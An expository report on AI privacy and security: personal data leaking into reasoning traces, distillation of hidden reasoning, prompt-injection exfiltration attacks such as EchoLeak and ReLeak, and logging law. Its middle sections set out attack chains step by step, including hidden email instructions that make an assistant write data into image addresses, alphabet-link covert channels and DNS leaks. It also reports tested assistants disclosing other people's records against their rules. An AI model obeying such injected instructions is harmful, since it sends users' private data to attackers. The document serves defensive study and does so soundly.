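The danger is clearer when the data belongs to somebody else. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, set up assistants for fictional organisations such as a hospital and a tax office. Each assistant had three people's records in its system prompt and a rule to share a record only with the person it described. A logged-in user then tried to get somebody else's data. These are the results with reasoning switched on, as shares of complete replies:

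| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the reasoning | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75% | 13% | 89% |

Switching reasoning on for Qwen3 8B cut the leaks in answers from 55% to 42%, but total exposure reached 65% because many replies that withheld a record in the answer had already repeated it in the reasoning. An operator who checked only the answers would wrongly conclude that privacy had improved.

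These rates are for users who were trying to get other people's data. One request in seven asked for the data outright, and the rest were indirect, such as asking for a translation of a record. When the user asked about something unrelated, such as opening hours or a form's deadline, most models repeated other people's records in 7% of replies or fewer. Olmo 3 7B did so in up to 32%, so an unrelated question can also put another person's data into a trace.

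Refusals would have leaked information even if the reasoning trace had been hidden. When a user asked Qwen3 32B whether somebody had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who didn't. The model had checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding to refuse. Half the people in this test had a diagnosis, so anyone who took a refusal to mean "yes" would have been right three times in four.

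Reasoning also prevented some leaks. When a user claimed to be another person's authorised representative but had logged in under a different name, Gemma 4 12B released the data 84% of the time without reasoning and 3% with it. An operator who switched reasoning off to keep sensitive data out of the traces could therefore make the answers less safe.

### Why an instruction did little

Otroshi Shahreza reran the test with an added instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning. The share of replies that leaked personal data only in the reasoning did not fall significantly for any model. It went from 22% to 23% for Qwen3 8B and from 13% to 17% for Olmo 3 7B.

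Private details leak into a model's reasoning partly because the model works things out by writing. To decide whether a person's age matters for a restaurant booking, it often starts by writing the age down. Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces and classed about three-quarters of the leaks as plain recollection, in which the model restated one item from the profile. They compare instructing a model not to mention such details to telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant.

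Training is probably another reason, since developers mostly teach models to follow instructions in their answers. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, found that Qwen3 14B followed 90% of a set of general instructions in its answers but only 38% in its reasoning. They then trained six models on sets of at most 3,000 examples that included instructions about how to reason. None of the examples concerned privacy. Some asked the model to reason in bullet points, others in the voice of Albert Einstein.

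Using one set of added weights for the reasoning and another for the answer raised the models' privacy scores by about 22 points on average in each of two tests, and by 51.9 points in the best case, though it sometimes made the models less useful. The gains are good evidence that the failure comes partly from how developers train models, and that better wording in a system prompt is unlikely to fix it.

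### Filtering the trace

An operator can also remove private data from a reasoning trace after the model has written it. Green and colleagues replaced the data in finished traces with placeholders before the models wrote their answers. On average this improved the privacy of the answers by about 3 points and cut their usefulness by 8. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B it made no difference to privacy, because both took the data from the original prompt. Filtering only the copy that people see or that goes into a log would avoid the loss of usefulness, since the model could still use its unfiltered reasoning.

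Ahrend and colleagues compared five filters on the output of six models. The simplest looked for patterns, such as the @ sign in an email address. Another, a small classifier, learned from examples which words tend to accompany private data. A third, GLiNER2, is a compact language model that finds names, numbers and other specified items. The last two were general chatbots, o4-mini and Claude Opus, used as judges. The weighted score reflects both false alarms and missed leaks, and counts a credit card or social security number nine times as heavily as a name or job title.

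| Filter | Leaks caught | Weighted score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41% | 0.63 |
| Small classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 |

On average, Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. Scores varied widely with the model being tested. Opus had a nearly perfect weighted score on the output of Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, where simple patterns did best with 0.64. GLiNER2 never fell below 0.62, which makes it the safer choice for an operator who changes models often. It is also small enough to run on the operator's own machine, which avoids sending sensitive data to another company that hosts the judge.

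The study counted only exact repetitions, so it did not measure how often a trace paraphrases a record, for example by calling somebody "a diabetic in her seventies". No filter in the comparison was good enough to rely on alone for medical records. As with passwords in a system prompt, it is safer to keep the data from the model. Ordinary software can check who has logged in and pass on only that person's record.

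### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation by a competitor without permission is a form of copying.

Suppose the teacher answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" with "408". A student that sees only the answer learns one fact. If it also sees that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408, it can learn a method that works for other numbers. For a question q, reasoning r and answer a, training on answers alone raises the probability Pr(a | q). Training on both raises

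Pr(r, a | q) = Pr(r | q) × Pr(a | q, r).

A student model trained on the reasoning gets a correction for every token and learns to derive the answer from the steps instead of producing the answer directly.

Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, tested how much a competitor could gain from a model that is supposed to hide its reasoning. They used prompts that led open-weight Qwen3 models to write out reasoning in their visible replies, then trained a smaller, older Qwen model on that reasoning. Averaged across mathematics and programming tests, the smaller model scored 2.09 times as high as one trained on answers alone. It scored 96.7% as high as one trained on the hidden reasoning itself.

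The comparison with answers makes the gain look larger than it was. These are the scores, in per cent, with Qwen3 14B as the teacher:

| Student's training material | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 2.2 | 26.0 |
| Answers only | 25.5 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Summaries of the reasoning | 69.3 | 8.9 | 26.0 |
| Exposed reasoning | 75.8 | 13.3 | 31.5 |
| Hidden reasoning | 70.3 | 13.3 | 32.2 |

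Training on answers alone made the student much worse than before, presumably because it learned to answer without working the problem out. Training on exposed reasoning raised its average score by about a fifth compared with the untrained student. That is a substantial gain from 10,000 questions, but far from a doubling. The researchers also reported whichever version of each student did best on these same tests, which tends to inflate the scores.

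The same prompts exposed much less of some teacher models' reasoning. The text they produced from Qwen3.6 27B and the largest Qwen3 model bore little resemblance to those models' normal hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues did not test commercial models, whose terms of use restrict this kind of extraction.

In September 2026, Luo, Ren and colleagues used an ordinary API feature to get four commercial models to write out reasoning that the customer could read (*Capable yet Parsimonious*). On 80 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25% without reasoning, 91% with visible reasoning and 98% with its built-in reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved 94% with visible reasoning and 98% with built-in reasoning. Visible reasoning was sometimes less effective. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 24% to 27%, while built-in reasoning raised it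 to 33%.

The models wrote this reasoning anew, with their built-in reasoning switched off or, for Astra, at its lowest setting. It doesn't show that anyone recovered a trace the companies had stored, and outsiders can't check how closely it resembles one. A competitor may not care, since reasoning that leads to the right answer is useful whether or not it matches the original.

Luo and colleagues also gave one model's reasoning to another as a guide, without training on it. Most traces worked nearly as well for the second model, but Astra's were so terse that weaker models sometimes failed to give an answer already stated in the trace. Terse reasoning may therefore protect a model a little from weak imitators, but would probably do less against a well-funded competitor that already has a strong model.

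### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

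DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. But Anthropic lists only coding and tool use as MiniMax's targets. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and it may have had little interest in hidden reasoning. A competitor can learn a lot from finished code and from the sequence of tools an agent uses, and a provider can't hide either from a paying customer.

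In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and lists the extraction of reasoning among the tactics. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, a campaign to extract protected reasoning from the company's models had begun by the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

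Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence for who was responsible. It seems well established that large campaigns took place, since several organisations describe similar activity, but how much the campaigns improved the rival models is much less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of the rival companies' development strategy, but a count of requests can't show that.

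### Should providers hide the reasoning?

The main providers already hide exact traces and show users a summary at most. They do this partly for commercial reasons, since a company that spent heavily on training doesn't want to give competitors a shortcut. They also make a safety argument. Anthropic warns that a distilled model may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cybersecurity. The safety argument seems sound but limited, since a rival developer could add safeguards of its own.

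Hiding a model's reasoning is also becoming more effective. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now scans the requests a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning and discards stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. OpenAI tested only the attacks it had thought to include, so a new method could succeed more often.

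In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. A campaign of 16 million exchanges, cut by 99%, would still yield 160,000, sixteen times as many as the questions Lu and colleagues used. But a frontier developer would need far more data than Lu and colleagues needed for their small student model, so the reduction could still matter a great deal.

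Competitors can also buy conversations from third parties, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct attacks. The cut-rate resellers that Dragos caught logging their customers' requests would be well placed to supply these conversations. A conversation sold this way to train a rival model could include the customer's private data.

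When a provider hides the trace, users lose a way to check the model's reasoning. A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, and Luo and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can tell without the trace. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A customer who saw in the trace that an agent was about to delete the wrong files could stop it. Safety monitors also read these traces, but they can do so without users seeing them. Models sometimes leave out of the trace what influenced an answer, but it can still give a useful warning before an irreversible action.

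Showing summaries of a model's reasoning instead of exact traces is a fairly good compromise between informing users and preventing copying. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a student model trained on summaries did no better on average than an untrained one, though its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test rose from 2.2% to 8.9%. In OpenAI's own tests on coding and defensive security, student models also learned more from exact traces than from summaries. A summary may be enough for a user who wants to know roughly how a model reached its answer, but somebody investigating why an agent deleted a file needs the exact steps, because a summary may leave out the one that went wrong.

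Summaries do much less for privacy. An accurate summary can still be a serious leak, as in "The patient has HIV, so the request should be refused." The operator of a public assistant should treat summaries and traces like any other output, and keep both from people who have no right to the data in them. But someone who runs a model at home on their own files gains nothing from having its reasoning hidden.

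On balance, hiding exact traces from anonymous customers of the strongest models seems justified. Hiding them from a company whose agents can change its own files or spend its money is much harder to justify. Providers could offer such customers full traces after checking who they are, but the checks would have to be good. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often got their accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, whose members a provider might be inclined to trust.

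## When an attacker makes an assistant send data out

Someone who wants a company's files may have no account on its AI assistant and no way to watch its network traffic, but can usually email its staff. If the assistant reads the email and follows instructions hidden in it, it can send the files to the attacker, which is exfiltration rather than an accidental leak. This technique, called prompt injection, lets the attacker create the channel and choose what goes through it, while someone who studies packet sizes or cache timing can use only the signals the system happens to give off.

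Prompt injection works because nothing in the text a model receives reliably marks which parts are instructions. Office assistants make the problem worse by using retrieval. When an employee asks a question, software searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract.

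### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could take data from it by sending one email. Only employees could use their company's Copilot, and Copilot couldn't send emails. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack got around both limits:

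1. The attacker emails an employee. The message covers many office topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot's search is likely to retrieve it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
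4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which delivers the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The image address works like the bill in Lampson's 1973 paper, a legitimate message that can also carry somebody else's data.

Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but recognised only the most common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from permitted sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from any other address on request. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email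 included an instruction not to refer to it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

Aim Labs showed that the whole chain worked on Microsoft's product. The attack could expose anything Copilot had in its context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and Aim Labs published the details in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" means that people were using the product, not that a customer's data was stolen. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Microsoft was best placed to check, since one of its own services fetched the attacker's address, but an attack designed to leave no visible sign is hard to rule out completely.

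Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen the basic method in about a dozen products. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data.

### New exits in 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team examined Copilot again. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (3 December 2026) described three more zero-click attacks, all of which began with an unread email. AI agents helped find them by writing test cases and analysing Copilot's refusals, according to Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email", 2026).

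One of the three again put data in an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched. Bing had been on the list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in 2025. An attack called SearchLeak had also sent data out through Bing, but only after the victim clicked a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and that nobody had reported criminals using it. The fix evidently still left some way to send data out through Bing.

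Another attack made Copilot write private data into a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in tests they sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment where it runs small programs. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this environment, but the researchers sent data directly from it to an outside server.

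Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw in September and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but Copilot's history supports it, because the abilities to write files and run code each gave attackers another way to get data out.

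Agents with web access have less obvious exits. Claude's chat service has a tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had restricted to addresses that the user typed or a search returned. This stopped Claude from composing an address with private data in it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and text on the site led Claude to spell out facts about its user by following them in order. No single address contained anything private, but the site's record of visits did. Each choice among 26 links conveys

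log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

so a ten-letter surname takes only ten page visits. Paul recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also stops it from following them for honest reasons.

Agents that handle files can leak far more data at once. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could by default contact only a few sites, but one was Anthropic's API. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files through that API to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without asking. In an attack reported in May, opening such an email loaded images from outside sites, and the image addresses could contain download links to the user's files.

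In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that data about Salesforce clients' customers could leak through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. A lookup sends the name to outside servers, so a name containing private data can leak that data even if no web page loads.

Most of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers, and there are few records of actual thefts. But Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools of this kind to use against AI agents.

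### Three conditions for theft

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) identifies three things that such an attack needs: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to give the model malicious instructions, or no way to get the data out.

The argument is close to true by definition as an account of what this kind of theft requires. It doesn't cover other harms, and an injected instruction could still make an assistant delete a file or give a wrong answer. Willison also makes the stronger claim that any system with all three conditions has a serious security hole. Whether that is true depends on how well the model resists hidden instructions, and models have improved at this. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether one of the conditions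 is absent.

A company's own sales database can contain an attacker's instructions, even though it may look like trusted content. Salesforce lets visitors to a client's website submit their details through a form, and whatever they type goes into the client's database. In an attack called ForcedLeak, disclosed in September 2025, researchers used the form to plant instructions that Salesforce's agent read when an employee asked about that entry. Users can also overlook the private data an assistant has access to. Paul's website obtained its information from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, which an attacker can target even when the user has attached no files.

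An assistant that has no tools and can't send messages can still leak data through the browser that displays its answers. The Copilot that Aim Labs attacked was close to this, and data could get out when the browser loaded an image. If a law firm uses such an assistant to answer questions about clients' files and incoming letters, the firm should also make it display only plain characters, without images or clickable links.

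That stops the assistant from sending data out automatically, but a person can still send it. A letter from the other side might contain a hidden instruction to mention the client's lowest acceptable settlement in any reply. A lawyer who asks the assistant to draft the reply may not notice the figure before sending it. An injected instruction could also make the assistant give unusually long answers whenever a file mentions a merger, creating a covert channel for an eavesdropper on the firm's encrypted traffic.

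Both attacks are much harder than EchoLeak, because one depends on a lawyer being careless and the other requires the attacker to have a position on the network. For most purposes, a plain-text display therefore removes the third condition, as long as no other program acts on the text. The files in ReLeak leaked because a background service processed them after the conversation ended.

### Restricting where data can go

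Willison argues that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove, because an assistant without access to private data or outside information is much less useful. The common method is an allowlist, which restricts the system to contacting listed sites. Allowlists have a poor record. EchoLeak used a permitted service that forwarded requests elsewhere, and the attack on Claude Cowork used a permitted site where the attacker had an account.

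ForcedLeak used an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted, which the researchers registered. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests. An allowlist controls which site receives the data but not who can read it there, so it needs to exclude every site that forwards requests or accepts uploads from strangers, and few useful allowlists would do that.

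Controls can also fail to cover one of the routes by which data can leave. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an office agent that leaked project tickets and internal documents despite a setting meant to let organisations control its web searches.

OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. These limits are fixed rules, so injected text can't remove them by manipulating the model. OpenAI says that injected instructions can still reach ChatGPT and affect its answers. The mode also disables some functions, and OpenAI's head of security recommends it only for people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker, which seems fair, since OpenAI would otherwise have little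 reason to offer the mode.

### Recognising hidden instructions

A company could instead try to keep malicious instructions from reaching or influencing the model. Microsoft's classifier failed against EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks. Ravia points out that the EchoLeak email could easily have been a real request to its recipient, which makes it inherently hard to detect. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text and telling the model never to obey it, but this works only if the model follows that rule every time.

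Newer models are much better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, in which software decides whether to block an action instead of asking the user.

If all 720 attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But repeated attempts at one scenario tend to fail for the same reason. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project's set-up. The agent would install it for what seemed a good reason, and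 the package would then steal the data itself.

Small failure rates matter because attackers can keep trying. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 emails. Willison has therefore called 99% "a failing grade" in security. A defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement would avoid this problem.

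### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what a model can do if untrusted text misleads it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One model receives the request but not the applications, and writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie. A second model reads the applications and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a security policy before using any tool.

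An application might contain an instruction to email everything to a stranger. The second model may try to obey it, but it can't send an email, and the program has no step for sending one. The injected text could still corrupt data that the program uses, such as a recipient's address. The security policy is meant to catch this, for example by blocking the release of private data to anyone not entitled to see it.

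*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while performing comparably on ordinary tasks. The protection weakens when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave the job-application task to a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read the database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two.

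The coordinator included the summary, which contained a hidden instruction, in its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, so the model that plans the next agent's work never reads the data.

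The evaluation covered five models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two probably understates the importance of the gap in protection between agents, because the results average over a fixed set of attacks, while an attacker who knew how the system worked would target that gap. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, modestly for the strongest models and more so for weaker ones.

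All these agents ran without a security policy, because the right policy depends on the organisation. The figures therefore measure whether injected text could change the agents' plan, not whether it could alter data within a permitted step. CaMeL might not have stopped EchoLeak by itself. If the second model read the attacker's email together with private files, it could put private data into an image address in its summary. The program would then display the summary as planned, and the browser would send the data out when it loaded the image. An operator would still have to block external images or treat displaying an answer as a way of sending data.

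### Asking a person first

Many agents ask for permission before doing anything risky, which in theory lets a person stop them from sending data out. Willison describes a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, with 1,053 paid developers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, which means about one in nine would still have gone through.

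People stop reading requests that appear every few minutes. They might pay more attention if an agent asked only before rare, irreversible actions, but this test didn't measure that. Approval also covers only what the software counts as an action. The browser in EchoLeak loaded the image without asking, and Copilot Cowork needed no permission to email its own user.

### Keeping private data out of reach

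Reducing an agent's access to private data limits the damage even if every other defence fails. For coding agents, Willison recommends supplying passwords and keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

This is harder for an office assistant, since people use it to search their private files. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. A company could go further and use separate assistants for outside mail and internal documents. But an employee who wanted to check a client's email against the contract would still need one assistant that could read both.

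## How much an operator should log

A company that suspects its AI assistant has sent files to a stranger will want to know which email caused it and which files were sent. Usually only a log can show this. But a log detailed enough to show both contains the email and parts of the files, so attackers have a reason to steal the log too.

The conflict can be set out as an argument:

1. Operators can't investigate attacks and misuse without records.
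2. The records that help investigators also contain users' secrets.
3. Outsiders may steal any stored record, find it exposed or demand it in court.
4. Each additional record therefore both protects users and endangers them.

All three premises are roughly true, but they are truer of some records than others. An operator also needs to know how large the protection and the danger are before deciding what to keep, and the conclusion doesn't establish either.

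### When investigators need records

Incident responders have a good case for recording everything, because nobody can tell in advance which request will matter. An operator that keeps only the messages its classifier flags will have no record of the attacks that get past it, such as the EchoLeak email, which Microsoft's classifier missed.

Records also help identify who was affected. The keys Dragos planted could show only that thieves had copied Dragos's own prompts. The providers would need their own records to find out which real customers had lost data.

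Regulators can also argue for logging on grounds of fairness. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, the applicant can properly challenge the decision only if somebody can reconstruct how the system reached it. The bank may prefer that nobody can. If operators could choose how much to log, those that kept no records would benefit because their decisions would be harder to challenge.

These arguments support keeping records, but not necessarily the text of conversations. A log of who opened a database and when helps show whether anyone copied it, and it contains few secrets. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends audit logs of access to training data and models. It also recommends tamper-evident logging, which reveals later changes to the record, because an insider who misuses a system may be able to edit its log.

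The second premise is therefore the weakest. The coalition describes another method that doesn't depend on storing conversations. During testing, developers record which operations a model's software normally performs, such as opening files or contacting other machines. If hidden instructions later make the software contact an unfamiliar machine, this departure can trigger an alarm.

### What standards and laws ask for

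MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes two catalogues that give conflicting advice on logging. ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which covers mistakes in software generally, lists writing sensitive information to a log file as a weakness (CWE-532) and advises developers to keep secrets out of logs. A chatbot operator who logged every input would soon have this weakness, because users paste passwords into chats. To follow both catalogues, the operator has to remove secrets before writing the log.

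NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning describes monitoring and logging users' activity as a way to detect and respond to attempted attacks. Its *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) warns that logs may capture passwords and the content of emails, which creates a risk from the people who review the logs as well as from intruders. OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure recommends cleaning data before training and having clear policies on retention and deletion, but leaves the operator to decide how long to keep a conversation.

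The main logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. But the EU's general data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

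A logged event can be less than a whole conversation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A recruitment tool could arguably comply by recording the time, the model version, the application's reference number and the score, without copying the application itself.

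The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### How a court overrode a deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because they could show how often it reproduced their work. But OpenAI had promised users that when they deleted a chat, it would permanently delete it within 30 days.

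On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would normally have deleted, and to store them separately. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. This is an advantage of ZDR when the provider keeps its promise, but some providers did not in Dragos's tests.

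OpenAI appealed, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is weak evidence about most people who delete chats, who may, for example, have asked about a divorce. But a court can't recover a deleted conversation that later proves relevant, so it may require much less evidence to order a company to preserve data than to order its disclosure.

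OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. An order of 9 October confirmed the change, with exceptions. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) quotes a report that the logs already saved would remain accessible and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In an October update, OpenAI said it would continue to store some users' data dating from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

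OpenAI's retention policy allowed for this. In it, OpenAI promises to delete data within 30 days unless it has to keep the data "for legal or security reasons". Somebody who deleted a chat in June 2025 could have read this exception, but probably didn't expect a newspaper's copyright claim to trigger it.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually agreed to begin with the 20 million OpenAI offered. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. These conversations all predated the preservation order, so they came largely from the history OpenAI was already keeping for its users.

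In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that only a tiny share had anything to do with the case. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 to 20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200 conversations.

In its brief, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search for conversations that copied the publishers' articles, using keywords and runs of words from those articles, and to hand over only the matches. For the rest, the two sides could use classifiers that count how often people use ChatGPT for news, coding and so on, without anyone reading the conversations. The publishers did not accept this. Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* explains that Wang considered conversations without copied articles relevant too, because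 they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. Such competition is relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was "fair use", which US copyright law permits.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. The courts relied on three protections for users: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users. The protective order is a substantial safeguard against publication, but it doesn't help users who didn't want a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats at all.

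OpenAI also argued that removing names and numbers leaves much private information behind, such as medical details, secret source code or a trading strategy. It cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 users with their names removed, from which two Times reporters identified one user. Wang had also refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI chats, which contained the same kinds of private information. These are good objections to the production order, and they apply equally to an operator that deletes the names from its stored logs and calls them anonymous.

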